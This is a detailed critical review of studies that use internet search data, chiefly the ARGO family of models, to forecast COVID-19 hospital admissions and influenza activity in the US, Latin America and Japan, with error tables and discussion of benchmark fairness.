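Wang and colleagues tested the admissions model on all of 2021. For each of the year's 52 Mondays, they forecast admissions one and two weeks ahead, nationally and by state. Each forecast used a model fitted only on earlier dates, but the team ran the test afterwards, when they could already look up the outcomes.

They compared ARGO with seven other forecasts. They computed two of these themselves, AR7 and the persistence baseline, using the same 56-day window. The persistence baseline repeats last week's total. The other five came from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public collection of weekly forecasts that more than 100 teams submitted in one format during the pandemic. The hub ensemble is the median of those forecasts. The hub baseline is also a form of persistence, but repeats the latest day's admissions instead of last week's.

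The last three were single teams that remained after Wang and colleagues dropped teams with missing or misaligned forecasts. MOBS-GLEAM and JHUAPL-Bucky simulate how an infection spreads through a population. GT-DeepCOVID is a neural network that uses COVID-19 counts and data on people's movements.

### National results

The figures below are errors in the weekly number of US admissions. The single-team results come from the preprint.

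| Model | RMSE, 1 week | RMSE, 2 weeks | MAE, 1 week | MAE, 2 weeks | Correlation, 1 week | Correlation, 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 4,668 | 14,011 | 2,897 | 9,436 | 0.988 | 0.906 |
| AR7 | 6,408 | 15,751 | 4,726 | 10,957 | 0.973 | 0.834 |
| MOBS-GLEAM | 8,211 | 15,909 | 6,580 | 11,714 | 0.960 | 0.937 |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 9,180 | 17,705 | 6,482 | 12,721 | 0.943 | 0.815 |
| Hub ensemble | 9,578 | 16,327 | 6,302 | 10,856 | 0.942 | 0.851 |
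| Hub baseline | 10,442 | 19,211 | 7,168 | 13,183 | 0.916 | 0.738 |
| Persistence | 10,528 | 19,831 | 7,033 | 13,634 | 0.918 | 0.732 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 12,394 | 18,201 | 9,122 | 12,945 | 0.915 | 0.877 |

ARGO had the smallest error in every column, and only MOBS-GLEAM beat it on correlation, two weeks ahead. Its RMSE was 27% below AR7's at one week and 11% below at two. Wang and colleagues call the two-week reduction "slightly lower", but it is less than half as large. (The preprint also gives 14,183 for ARGO's two-week RMSE in one table and 14,011 in another. The gap is about 1% and does not change the ranking.)

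Wang and colleagues' evidence on turning points comes mostly from plots of the forecasts. They concluded from these plots that ARGO was the only method to capture, at both horizons, the peaks around April and September 2021 and the December surge, which they link to the Omicron variant. But ARGO's two-week forecasts overshot in late summer and took until October to recover. Errors in two-week forecasts take longer to correct because the newest training example pairs today's admissions with inputs from two weeks ago.

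### How much AR7 explains

ARGO's one-week RMSE is about half that of the hub ensemble. AR7, which uses no searches, also beat the ensemble by a wide margin, so ARGO's lead alone does not show that searches are very valuable. The table splits this lead into the part that AR7 already achieves and the rest.

| Difference in error | RMSE, 1 week | RMSE, 2 weeks | MAE, 1 week | MAE, 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
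| Ensemble minus ARGO | 4,911 | 2,316 | 3,405 | 1,420 |
| Ensemble minus AR7 | 3,170 | 576 | 1,576 | −101 |
| AR7 minus ARGO | 1,741 | 1,740 | 1,830 | 1,522 |

On RMSE, AR7 accounts for about two thirds of ARGO's lead over the ensemble at one week and a quarter at two weeks. On MAE, it accounts for a little under half at one week and none at two weeks, when AR7 did slightly worse than the ensemble. The last row of the table shows the part of the lead that could come from searches.

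ARGO's advantage could also come from its other inputs, its decay weights or its separate equation for each day ahead. A standard autoregressive model instead forecasts tomorrow, treats that forecast as an observation when forecasting the next day, and repeats this for each later day. An early error therefore carries through the whole fortnight.

Wang and colleagues plotted cases against admissions and found that the two rose and fell together with no obvious lag, so the case data probably gave little early warning. The vaccinated share rose quickly from February to June 2021 and slowly after that. It was close to a straight line over the week or two that most influences each fit, so the model could use it as a simple trend term.

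### Removing one input at a time

Wang and colleagues refitted ARGO's state forecasting model four times, each time leaving out one input (admissions, confirmed cases, the vaccinated share or searches) and keeping the rest. The full model was more accurate than all four reduced versions at both horizons, and the version without searches had the highest errors.

A removal test measures how hard an input is to replace, so the searches are not necessarily the most useful of the four inputs, even though removing them hurt the forecasts most. Without a state's own past admissions, the model still has its neighbours' latest admissions and the state's confirmed cases, which carry much of the same information, whereas no other input resembles the searches.

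The result is still evidence that the searches help. Each forecast is based on the equivalent of about nine days of data, so removing eleven inputs gives the model fewer ways to fit noise. If the searches had been useless, removing them would probably have reduced the errors.

The main text of the article ranks the versions but leaves the size of the differences to a supplementary table. The state averages give a rough upper limit on how much the searches helped. One week ahead, the average RMSE across states was 171 for ARGO and 193 for AR7, a difference of 22 admissions, or 12% of AR7's error. Unless ARGO's other additions made the forecasts worse, the searches account for no more than that difference. Two weeks ahead, the limit is 25 admissions, or 6%.

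None of the four versions used searches alone, so the test cannot show whether searches alone predict admissions well enough. The team also concluded that they do not, because the versions that kept searches but dropped another input did worse than the full model.

### State results

The gain over AR7 was smaller in the states than in the national forecast. These are averages over the 50 states and Washington DC.

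| Model | RMSE, 1 week | RMSE, 2 weeks | MAE, 1 week | MAE, 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 171 | 374 | 115 | 244 |
| AR7 | 193 | 399 | 134 | 276 |
| Hub ensemble | 259 | 428 | 162 | 265 |
| Persistence | 266 | 469 | 179 | 322 |
| Hub baseline | 297 | 482 | 193 | 320 |

ARGO's average RMSE across states was 12% lower than AR7's for forecasts one week ahead and 6% lower for forecasts two weeks ahead. Large states dominate these averages because they have more admissions and so larger errors. In the preprint's state-by-state results, Florida, California and Texas together account for 46% of ARGO's average one-week gain over AR7, and Florida alone accounts for 23%.

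ARGO had a lower RMSE than AR7 in 40 of the 51 regions at each horizon. It had a lower RMSE than all seven rival models in 37 regions one week ahead and in 26 two weeks ahead. The hub ensemble beat it in five regions one week ahead and in 13 two weeks ahead. The broadcaster VOA noted in its report on the study that some single models outperform ARGO, which is clearest in the state results. Two weeks ahead, JHUAPL-Bucky had a lower RMSE than ARGO in Maryland and New Jersey, and MOBS-GLEAM did in Texas and South Carolina.

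The next table gives the RMSE for some of the places where ARGO lost, with Florida for contrast. Each cell lists the one-week figure, then the two-week figure.

| Region | ARGO | AR7 | Persistence | Hub ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | 13.3 / 18.0 | 17.2 / 22.8 | 13.0 / 16.8 | 15.3 / 17.6 |
| Idaho | 52.3 / 75.9 | 51.6 / 78.2 | 48.4 / 79.0 | 49.1 / 70.9 |
| Washington DC | 52.2 / 90.2 | 43.9 / 83.0 | 60.2 / 94.9 | 54.6 / 84.1 |
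| Minnesota | 84.6 / 162.3 | 91.0 / 149.8 | 93.0 / 155.3 | 99.4 / 157.4 |
| North Carolina | 325.9 / 499.2 | 218.3 / 456.0 | 299.5 / 558.4 | 303.0 / 512.8 |
| Florida | 539.5 / 1,871 | 799.8 / 2,213 | 1,602 / 2,994 | 1,611 / 2,738 |

In Vermont, persistence (repeating last week's number) beat ARGO at both one and two weeks ahead. The state has so few admissions that much of the weekly change is chance, and a model with many inputs can easily fit that chance variation as a trend. In Idaho, persistence was best only at one week, and the hub ensemble was best at two. Persistence beat ARGO in six regions at each horizon, most of them with small populations.

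Whether ARGO beat AR7 in Washington DC depends on the error measure. Its one-week RMSE was higher than AR7's, but its MAE was lower, at 26.8 against 29.3, because its forecasts were usually closer but occasionally far off. ARGO did worst against AR7 in North Carolina, where its one-week RMSE was about 50% higher but its MAE was only 12% higher, which again suggests a few very large misses.

AR7 beat ARGO at both horizons in five regions: Washington DC, Maine, Colorado, North Carolina and Louisiana. These regions have little obvious in common, but their local waves may have followed national searches less closely than waves elsewhere did.

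### Was the hub comparison fair?

The hub's teams submitted their forecasts live, using the figures the government had published by then. Wang and colleagues ran ARGO, AR7 and persistence later, on data that hospitals had had time to complete and correct. For a forecast made on a Monday, ARGO also used that day's admissions, which the teams could not yet have had.

AR7's national RMSE was 33% below the hub ensemble's at one week but only 4% below at two. This fits the effect of having a few extra days of complete data, which should help much more with the coming week than with the week after. A model that uses only seven past values should not beat the median forecast of many specialist teams by a third, so part of the one-week gap probably comes from the extra data, which ARGO also had.

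Comparing two versions of persistence gives a rough idea of the effect. The hub produced one live, and Wang and colleagues computed the other afterwards. Nationally their errors are almost equal, at 10,442 and 10,528, but in some small states they differ widely. In Maine, the hub baseline had a one-week RMSE of 172, and the later version had 27. The hub baseline's MAE there was only 57, so a few very large misses must explain its high RMSE.

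The hub baseline in effect multiplies the latest day's count by seven, so one faulty daily figure distorts the whole week's forecast. The same spike would have inflated the later version's errors had it remained in the data, so it had probably been corrected by then. The hub ensemble had an RMSE of 33 in Maine, close to ARGO's 29, which suggests that taking a median protected it from most of the spike's effect.

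The comparison with AR7 doesn't have this problem, since both models ran on the same data. It is better evidence than the comparison with the hub, and the gain it shows is smaller.

The test also covers only one year, which limits what it can show. It has 52 forecast dates, but errors from neighbouring weeks in the same wave are closely related. Wang and colleagues describe three turning points or surges, in April, September and December, when the searches are supposed to be most useful. Another variant or a change in how people search could have given a different result.

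The main text gives no confidence intervals for the errors or for the differences between models. Its charts show how the errors vary across the 51 regions. ARGO's spread is the smallest on both RMSE and MAE, so its performance was fairly consistent across the country. If the regions were independent, a model no better than AR7 would beat it in 40 or more of them only about three times in 100,000. But the regions all went through the same national waves, so the evidence is weaker than that, and it is hard to say by how much.

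ARGO's forecasts are also single numbers without a range, so the weighted interval score cannot be used to evaluate them. The hub's teams supplied ranges, which planners need to decide how many spare beds to keep, but the study compares only single-number forecasts.

Another risk of retrospective tests is that the designers may adjust a model after seeing the results. The team matched search terms only to admissions from August to December 2020, but it did so later, and the list of candidates drew on a 2021 study of COVID-19 deaths. The team also does not explain in the main text why the training window is 56 days or why each earlier day gets 0.8 times the weight of the next. In response to the worry about overfitting, it says the method is deliberately simple and uniform. All 52 models have the same settings, which leaves little room to tune any one of them, but those settings could still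 suit 2021 better than other years.

The study's lead researcher, Shihao Yang, told VOA that the model is valuable because its search data are independent of the usual health statistics. VOA also reported that such searches could help fill gaps where testing is sparse or health systems are weak. The 2021 test does not cover those settings, because US hospitals had to report admissions every day that year and ARGO always had a recent count to work from.

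### Other hospital models that use searches

Wang and colleagues found only one earlier hospital model that used search data, published by Philip Turk and three co-authors in 2021 as *A predictive internet-based model for COVID-19 hospitalization census*. It covers the Charlotte area in North Carolina and combines Google searches with scores from a healthcare chatbot that people used to check their symptoms. It is a vector error correction model, which assumes that several series share a long-run relationship and tend to return to it after drifting apart.

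The Charlotte model also predicts the hospital census, which is the number of patients in beds, whereas ARGO predicts admissions. Patients often stay for several days, so the census changes more slowly than admissions do, and the two models' errors are not comparable. Wang and colleagues criticise the Charlotte model because its search terms were chosen by hand from earlier literature and because it relies on chatbot data that many places don't have.

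Kandula, Pei and Shaman (2019), in *Improved forecasts of influenza-associated hospitalization rates with Google Search Trends*, dealt with later corrections to the data by using the hospitalisation rates that the CDC had first released each week. Those rates come from FluSurv-NET, a network of about 250 hospitals whose catchment areas hold 27 million people. The first figures are often far too low. In one week of the 2013–14 season, the rate for adults aged 18 to 49 was first reported as 1.1 per 100,000 and was later revised to 2.4.

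Their forecasts come from a model of how flu spreads. It divides a population of $N$ people into $S$ who can catch the virus, $I$ who are infectious and the rest, who are immune for now:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{N-S-I}{L} - \frac{\beta(t)\,I S}{N} - m, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\beta(t)\,I S}{N} - \frac{I}{D} + m$$

$L$ is the average duration of immunity, $D$ is the average infectious period, and $m$ is the rate of infections from travel, 0.1 a day. The contact rate is $\beta(t) = R_0(t)/D$, where $R_0$ is the number of people that one case infects when nobody is immune. $R_0$ rises when the air is dry, because flu survives and spreads better then.

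Kandula and colleagues ran 300 copies of this model with different starting values. Each week a statistical filter adjusted all the copies towards the newest hospitalisation rate, and they then ran to the end of the season. The average of these runs gave a point forecast, and their spread gave the probabilities.

The CDC publishes a week's rate at least a week late, so Kandula and colleagues estimated the missing week from 280 search terms and added the estimate to the series as if it were a reported rate. They made the estimate with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They corrected the latest two published rates with another random forest, trained on how earlier figures had been revised.

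Each forecast's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, allowing an error of 10% for rates and one week for the timing of the peak. A perfect score is 0, and lower is worse. The table gives averages over six age categories and the three seasons from 2014–15 to 2016–17.

| Target | Published rates only | With corrected rates | With corrected rates and search estimate |
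|---|---|---|---|
| One week ahead | −2.73 | −2.33 | −2.13 |
| Two weeks ahead | −2.89 | −2.57 | −1.64 |
| Three weeks ahead | −2.99 | −2.74 | −2.78 |
| Four weeks ahead | −3.10 | −2.90 | −2.87 |
| Height of the peak | −2.35 | −1.87 | −1.87 |
| Week of the peak | −1.65 | −1.74 | −1.73 |
| All targets | −2.62 | −2.36 | −2.17 |

The overall scores mean that the forecasts typically gave the right answer a 7% chance with published rates only, 9% with corrected rates, and 11% with corrected rates plus the search estimate. Correcting the rates helped more than adding the searches. A forecast based only on the average of other seasons scored −2.74.

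More than four fifths of the improvement from the search estimate comes from forecasts two weeks ahead. The horizons count from the last week with a published rate, so "one week ahead" is a week that has already ended and "two weeks ahead" is the first week the search estimate does not cover. The searches made almost no difference to forecasts further ahead. They also did not improve forecasts of the peak's height or timing, both of which hospitals want to know.

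Oddly, the forecasts that used searches did better two weeks ahead than one week ahead. Kandula and colleagues explain that the one-week forecast is the search estimate itself, while the later ones come from the transmission model. They take this as a sign that the search estimate could be much better.

Some of the improvement may come from past counts rather than searches. The random forest also used a forecast from an autoregressive model of the hospitalisation rates, and Kandula and colleagues did not test a version with that forecast alone.

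The test also used some information from after the forecast dates. The models for each season were trained on all the other seasons, including later ones, and the search terms came from matching searches to hospitalisation rates from 2009–10 onwards, a period that appears to include the test seasons. The team argues that flu seasons are independent of one another. They also made live forecasts in 2017–18 with the same starting ranges for the transmission model, and the scores were similar to the retrospective ones, which is reassuring about the ranges but less so about the search terms.

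### Stronger models without searches

AR7 is a simple model, so a method that beats it may not beat a better model. In *A single autoregressive integrated moving average with exogenous variable outperforms ensembles*, Felix, Rohani and Drake (2026) of the University of Georgia looked for the best autoregressive model of flu admissions. They compared 29 approaches, none of which used search data, on the seasons from 2022 to 2024 in 48 states.

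Felix and colleagues started with ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average), an extension of the autoregressive model that can predict the change from week to week instead of the level and can use its own recent errors as inputs. An ARIMAX model adds outside series as inputs. For these, they tried temperature, the usual number of admissions for the time of year, admissions in neighbouring states and average admissions across the country, each lagged by one week.

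The biggest improvement came from modelling the logarithm of admissions and converting the forecasts back. Epidemics tend to grow by a percentage, and a rise from 100 to 200 admissions is the same size on a logarithmic scale as a rise from 1,000 to 2,000, whereas in plain counts the second is ten times larger. ARGO and AR7 both used plain counts in the 2021 test, so AR7 might have been harder to beat if it had used logarithms, although a percentage trend can also overshoot badly at a peak.

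The most useful outside series was the national average of admissions. The best model was a single, automatically tuned ARIMAX that used this average and a log transform. Combining many models usually did not help.

A state's ARGO model uses the admissions of neighbouring states but no national figure. It does use national searches, which rise and fall with admissions across the country. Some of what the searches contributed in the removal test may therefore have been information about the national wave, which the hospital counts also provide. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but it would be easy to check by adding national admissions to the state models and removing the searches again.

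A good model of past counts also needs a long enough record to learn from. *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* compared ARIMA models of flu admissions in every state with and without an artificially extended history. With only the short original record, the best ARIMA result in the 2022–23 and 2023–24 seasons was about 21% worse than persistence. With the longer history, the same type of model had errors 11% to 22% lower than persistence, depending on the season and horizon.

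An autoregressive benchmark can thus perform worse or clearly better than no model, depending on its data. Hospitals did not have to report flu admissions until February 2022, so the first seasons after that were hard for any method that learns from past counts. Search data go back much further, but a model cannot learn how searches relate to admissions without admissions data from the same period.

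An ARIMAX model can also use search volumes directly as its external series. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends* (2025) did this for US flu admissions, after cleaning the search data to address increasing zeros and noise.

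## Retrospective tests on influenza doctor visits

Researchers have tested ARGO on influenza for longer than on any other disease. Most of those tests target ILI, the share of doctor visits for flu-like symptoms, which differs from hospital admissions in ways that matter when forecasting from search data.

Hospital admissions count seriously ill patients who test positive, whereas ILI is the percentage of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness. ILI rises when more people come in with a fever and a cough, but also when fewer people come in for other reasons. Search data suit ILI well because it includes infections other than influenza. Someone who searches for "flu or cold" has symptoms but does not know the cause, and if they see a doctor, the visit can count towards ILI whatever the cause turns out to be. Only a small fraction of these people are admitted to hospital, usually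 some days later.

The task is also easier, because most ILI tests involve a nowcast of the week just ending, while the admissions model has to predict the next two weeks.

### The 2015 test

Yang and colleagues estimated national ILI for every week from 29 March 2009 to 11 July 2015, using CDC reports only up to the previous week. They used the CDC's corrected figures, but ARGO also performed best when they reran the test on the figures as first published. They compared ARGO with persistence, Google Flu Trends, an autoregressive model with three lags (AR3), and AR3 with Google Flu Trends as an extra input. They refitted ARGO and both AR3 models every week on two years of data.

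The table gives the persistence baseline's RMSE in percentage points of visits. The other columns give each model's RMSE divided by the baseline's, so a value below 1 means the model had a lower error than persistence.

| Period | Persistence (points) | ARGO | AR3 | AR3 + Google Flu Trends | Google Flu Trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 0.348 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 2.22 |
| 2009 pandemic | 0.600 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
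| 2010–11 | 0.339 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 1.11 |
| 2011–12 | 0.163 | 0.81 | 1.05 | 1.38 | 3.02 |
| 2012–13 | 0.499 | 0.69 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 4.45 |
| 2013–14 | 0.350 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2014–15 | 0.465 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

Over the whole period, ARGO's RMSE was 36% below AR3's. Yang and colleagues reported this as a relative efficiency of 2.40, meaning AR3's mean squared error was 2.4 times ARGO's. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.56 to 3.69, or an RMSE between 20% and 48% below AR3's. They calculated the interval by resampling the errors in blocks that averaged a year, because errors in neighbouring weeks are related. Six years of data contain only about six such blocks, so the interval is rough.

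ARGO's advantage over persistence varied a lot between seasons. Its RMSE was 0.81 times that of persistence in 2011–12 and 0.31 times in 2013–14, though its actual errors were similar, at 0.13 and 0.11 percentage points. The ratios differed mostly because ILI changed little from week to week in 2011–12, so last week's figure was already a good estimate.

During the 2009 pandemic, AR3 with Google Flu Trends had an RMSE 0.58 times that of persistence, lower than ARGO's 0.64. ARGO's use of past counts kept its estimates low when the outbreak began out of season. However, Google revised Google Flu Trends after the pandemic, so its estimates for 2009 may come from a model fitted to data from those weeks. ARGO's search terms for that period came only from data up to March 2009.

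ARGO's estimates were off at the height of the 2012–13 season because people searched for flu far more than in earlier years. Its timing of the peak was off by one week, compared with two weeks for an earlier model that reweighted individual search terms and about four for Google Flu Trends. Over the whole season, ARGO still had a much lower error than AR3, which did worse than persistence.

AR3 is a weak benchmark. It was only 4% better than persistence over the whole period, and it uses three past weeks while ARGO uses 52. Some of ARGO's advantage could therefore come from last year's season instead of from searches. The correlation between estimated and actual week-to-week changes in ILI was 0.76 for ARGO, 0.39 for AR3 and 0.44 for persistence, which suggests that the searches matter. But the test did not include the most useful comparison, ARGO with all 52 lags and no searches. Later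 studies in US states and in Latin America ran such a model.

### The same seasons with different search data

Ning, Hussain and Wang ran ARGO again in 2024 as a benchmark for ARGO-C, their variant that groups similar search terms. They used Google Trends data for up to 161 terms. The 2015 test used 100 terms and mostly Google Correlate data, which Yang and colleagues considered better than Google Trends data.

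For March 2009 to July 2015, the persistence baseline, which repeats last week's figure, had an RMSE of 0.347 in the 2024 study. This is almost the same as in the 2015 study, so the ILI figures had barely changed. ARGO's RMSE rose from 0.61 of persistence's in the 2015 study to 0.85 in the 2024 study. The ratio rose from 0.60 to 0.99 in 2010–11, which made ARGO's error about the same as persistence's, and from 0.31 to 0.53 in 2013–14. The lag structure or other settings may explain part of the increase, but the search data are the most likely cause.

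The 2015 national result is therefore probably closer to the best case than to a typical one. The gain that Preis and Moat found with Google Flu Trends also varied, from 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how much past data they used for fitting.

ARGO-C improved on ARGO in most seasons. It found 53 clusters among the 71 terms available in March 2009 and 45 among the 161 available later. The clusters do not always match the meaning of the words. "Flu treatment" and "treat flu" were in different clusters, while "flu Texas" and "flu report" were in the same one.

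The penalty on each cluster lets the model drop all of that cluster's terms together. But the ordinary lasso penalty gets 95% of the weight, so ARGO-C is very close to ARGO.

From March 2009 to March 2020, ARGO-C had an RMSE of 0.246 percentage points, compared with 0.261 for ARGO, 0.352 for persistence and 0.355 for an autoregressive model with one lag. ARGO alone achieved most of the gain over the autoregressive model. In a resampling test, ARGO-C's RMSE was 0.929 of ARGO's with a standard error of 0.050, so the difference could be chance. ARGO-C improved most on ARGO in 2010–11, when its RMSE was 31% lower, but ARGO did better in 2011–12, 2012–13 and 2017–18.

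Ning, Hussain and Wang ended their main comparison in March 2020, when COVID-19 began to distort the ILI data. They suggested forecasting laboratory-confirmed flu admissions in future work.

### Regions and states

Public health officials make most decisions about flu locally, but both the searches and the ILI figures are noisier for smaller areas. Ning, Yang and Kou developed ARGO2 for the US health department's ten regions in *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data* (2019). Google Trends gives search volumes for states but not for these regions, so they took a population-weighted average of the state figures in each region.

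ARGO2 works in two steps. It first estimates each region's ILI from that region's searches alone and estimates national ILI with ordinary ARGO. Regional search data contain many more zeros than national data, and a lasso filters out the sparse terms that track ILI poorly. It then predicts the change in ILI since last week for all ten regions together. Each region contributes three inputs: its change in the previous week, the change implied by the regional search estimate, and the change implied by the national estimate. If $Z$ is the list of ten changes and $W$ the list of 30 inputs, the prediction is

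$$\hat Z = \mu_Z + \Sigma_{ZW}\,\Sigma_{WW}^{-1}\,(W - \mu_W)$$

Here $\mu_Z$ and $\mu_W$ are averages over the past two years, $\Sigma_{ZW}$ holds the covariances between the changes and the inputs, and $\Sigma_{WW}$ those among the inputs. Because of these covariances, if ILI in two regions usually rises together, evidence of a rise in one raises the estimate for the other.

The matrix $\Sigma_{WW}$ has 465 distinct entries, too many to estimate well from 104 weeks of data. Ning and colleagues therefore assumed a simpler structure in which, for example, the errors of the regional search estimates are independent of one another. They also halved every covariance between different variables, which pulls the estimates towards last week's figure. This would halve the weight of a single input, but would reduce the combined weight of three closely agreeing inputs by only a quarter.

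From March 2009 to March 2018, ARGO2 had a mean squared error of 0.149, compared with 0.231 for persistence and 0.212 for a vector autoregressive model (VAR), which predicts each region from last week's ILI in all ten regions. Ning and colleagues describe this as a 30% error reduction over the VAR. Squaring makes gains look larger, and the reduction in root mean squared error is 16%.

Ning and colleagues fixed the method on 26 December 2016, so they could not have tuned it to the 2017–18 season. ARGO2's RMSE that season was 26% below the VAR's, a larger improvement than its average, which is good evidence against overfitting. Its 95% intervals were also well calibrated, containing the true value 94.96% of the time on average across the regions.

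Two research groups then applied ARGO to states. *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States leveraging Internet-based data* (Lu, Hattab and colleagues, 2019) fitted a separate ARGO model for each of 37 states, using searches, past ILI and electronic health records. It compared these models with AR52, a lasso with the same 52 lags of ILI but no searches or health records. AR52 is a fairer benchmark than AR3 because it also uses data from last year's season.

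ARGO had a lower RMSE than AR52 in 83 of 111 state-seasons (one state in one flu season) from 2012–13 to 2014–15. It had a lower mean absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the true value, in only 47. Lu and colleagues conclude that ARGO is more accurate than AR52 when flu is widespread and less accurate when there is little of it. Hospitals care more about the busy weeks, so the RMSE result is more relevant to them.

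Lu and colleagues also built a second model, Net, which estimates a state's ILI from its own past and from ILI in the other 36 states. The other states' figures for the current week are not out yet, so Net uses ARGO's estimates of them. Each week, their combined model, ARGONet, uses whichever of ARGO and Net had the smaller error over the previous one to three weeks. From September 2014 to May 2017, ARGONet had a lower RMSE than ARGO in 29 of the 37 states. It beat AR52 on at least two of three accuracy measures in 36 states, while ARGO alone did so in 32.

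That comparison makes the models look better than they are if AR52 is a poor forecaster. Yang, Ning and Kou (2021) found in *Use Internet search data to accurately track state level influenza epidemics* that ARGONet did worse than persistence in a large share of states. They took ARGONet's errors from the published article, and later corrections to state ILI may explain some of the difference. Lu and colleagues had access only to corrected state data, so nobody knows how ARGONet would have performed on the data as first reported.

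Yang, Ning and Kou's model, ARGOX, extends ARGO2 to 49 states, Washington DC and New York City. It uses national, regional and state searches but no health records. It predicts most states jointly, but predicts a few separately because their flu activity has little connection with that of other states. From October 2014 to March 2020, ARGOX had a mean squared error of 0.340, against 0.473 for persistence. Its RMSE was 15% lower on average, and it beat persistence in all 51 places.

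The VAR is a poor benchmark for states because its mean squared error was 1.556, more than three times that of persistence. It probably fits noise, since each of its equations estimates coefficients for 51 lagged values, plus a constant, from only 104 weeks of data. No available test compares ARGOX with a good model of past state counts, so it is unclear how much of the 15% comes from searches and how much from the links between places.

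### Latin America and Japan

Clemente, Lu and Santillana (2019), in *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance*, tested ARGO in eight Latin American countries from January 2012 to December 2016. Their target was the number of specimens that laboratories processed for flu testing, as reported to the World Health Organization. The specimens come from patients with suspected flu, including those who later test negative, and the count also depends on how many specimens clinics send in.

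Clemente and colleagues compared ARGO with AR52. ARGO used no health records here, so the comparison again isolates the contribution of the searches. The table gives the RMSE for the four countries with the largest reductions.

| Country | AR52 | ARGO | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 155 | 104 | 33% |
| Mexico | 243 | 184 | 24% |
| Peru | 48 | 40 | 16% |
| Chile | 131 | 119 | 9% |

Forecasts improved less in Argentina and Paraguay, and the searches did not help in Uruguay or Bolivia. Uruguay had many weeks without data, while Brazil, Mexico and Peru reported every week. Clemente and colleagues also found that it was important to use search terms matched to a country's own flu history, which suggests that one country's terms will not work well in another.

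ARGO timed seasonal peaks slightly better than AR52. Of the 39 peaks across the eight countries, ARGO placed 10 in the right week, 5 too early and 24 too late, while AR52 placed 7 in the right week, 2 too early and 30 too late. Using search data made late predictions less common, but most of ARGO's were still late.

Murayama, Shimizu and colleagues, a group in Japan that had no part in developing ARGO, used it as a benchmark in *Robust two-stage influenza prediction model considering regular and irregular trends* (2020). They predicted flu-like illness one week ahead in the United States and Japan. Their model first predicts the regular pattern from 26 weeks of past counts, then uses a neural network to predict the remaining error from 26 weeks of search data. ARGO instead fits past counts and searches together.

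The two models did about equally well in the United States. ARGO's MAE was 0.171 percentage points in 2016–17, against 0.216 for the two-stage model, and 0.329 against 0.321 in 2017–18. ARGO did clearly worse in Japan, where its MAE exceeded the two-stage model's by 22% in 2015–16, 64% in 2016–17 and 46% in 2017–18. Its percentage errors there were very large, averaging 990% in 2017–18, probably because there are few flu patients in summer, so even a modest miss is many times the true number.

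Murayama and colleagues tested a modified version of ARGO, with 20 search terms instead of 100 and a ridge penalty added to the lasso, which had not reduced errors in the 2015 tuning. They also did not report a model with past counts alone, so their comparison is better evidence about how to combine searches with counts than about whether to use searches.

They also replaced some of the US search values at random with zero or the maximum, to imitate faults in Google's service. With 5% of the values corrupted, ARGO's MAE rose by 5%. With 15% corrupted, it rose by 64%, compared with 19% for the two-stage model. The lasso can ignore a search term that has been useless for two years, but it can't guard against a bad value this week in a term it gives weight to.

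### Longer horizons and a stronger flu model

In *Using electronic health records and Internet search information for accurate influenza forecasting*, Yang, Santillana and colleagues (2017) extended ARGO from estimating current flu activity to forecasting it up to three weeks ahead. They added weekly data from athenahealth, whose record system covered more than 78,000 healthcare providers, on the shares of patients with flu, ILI and unspecified viral illness. These three measures, 52 lags and 129 search terms gave the model 184 inputs, and it had 104 weeks of training data.

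The team developed the model on data from July 2013 to February 2015, then tested it without changes on the period up to July 2016. The table compares the model with AR4, an autoregressive model with four lags. Each number is again the RMSE divided by the persistence baseline's RMSE.

| Week predicted | ARGO, 2013–15 | AR4, 2013–15 | ARGO, 2015–16 | AR4, 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current week | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
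| One week ahead | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Two weeks ahead | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Three weeks ahead | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

In the first period, ARGO's RMSE was 67% lower than AR4's for the current week and 49% lower three weeks ahead. In the later period, it was 62% lower for the current week but only 10% lower three weeks ahead. The later period is the better test because the team had fixed every setting before looking at that period's data, though it covers little more than one flu season.

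These gains don't show how much searches contribute on their own, because the model also used health records. The records count ILI visits at a large sample of practices and are available on the Monday after the week ends, so they are nearly an early version of the CDC's figure. Yang and colleagues did not include a version without the health records in the main comparison.

In *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts*, Osthus, Daughton and Priedhorsky (2019) asked whether search data still help an already strong model. They had developed the Dynamic Bayesian Model (DBM) at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It combines equations for how flu spreads with a statistical model of past seasons, and uses no internet data. In a retrospective comparison on national data, it had beaten every entry in the CDC's flu forecasting challenges of 2015–16 and 2016–17.

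They compared three versions of DBM. The original had no ILI figure for the latest week because the CDC had not yet published it. The second filled that gap with a nowcast from Google searches, and the third filled it with the true figure, which no forecaster could have had at the time. The third version shows the most that any nowcast could improve DBM.

The team made forecasts for the country and its ten regions in 25 weeks of each of the five seasons from 2012–13 to 2016–17. They gave the model the ILI figures available on each forecast date, which avoids the main weakness of many retrospective tests. They measured forecast skill, the typical probability that a forecast assigned to the correct answer, counting ILI levels within half a percentage point and timing within one week as correct.

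| Version of DBM | Average forecast skill |
|---|---|
| No nowcast | 0.368 |
| Nowcast from searches | 0.402 |
| True figure | 0.442 |

The search nowcast gave a little under half of the possible improvement. Osthus and colleagues note that the gain of 0.034 is about the difference between seventh and first place in the 2016–17 challenge. The gain was largest for the missing week and shrank with each further week. Forecasts of the season's start, timing and height improved only slightly, even with the true figure.

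Peak timing is hard to predict partly because small corrections to the data can move the peak. The CDC's May 2015 figures for the New York and New Jersey region showed the 2014–15 peak in late January, at 5.22% of visits. By March 2018, the corrected figures showed it in late December, at 5.25%.

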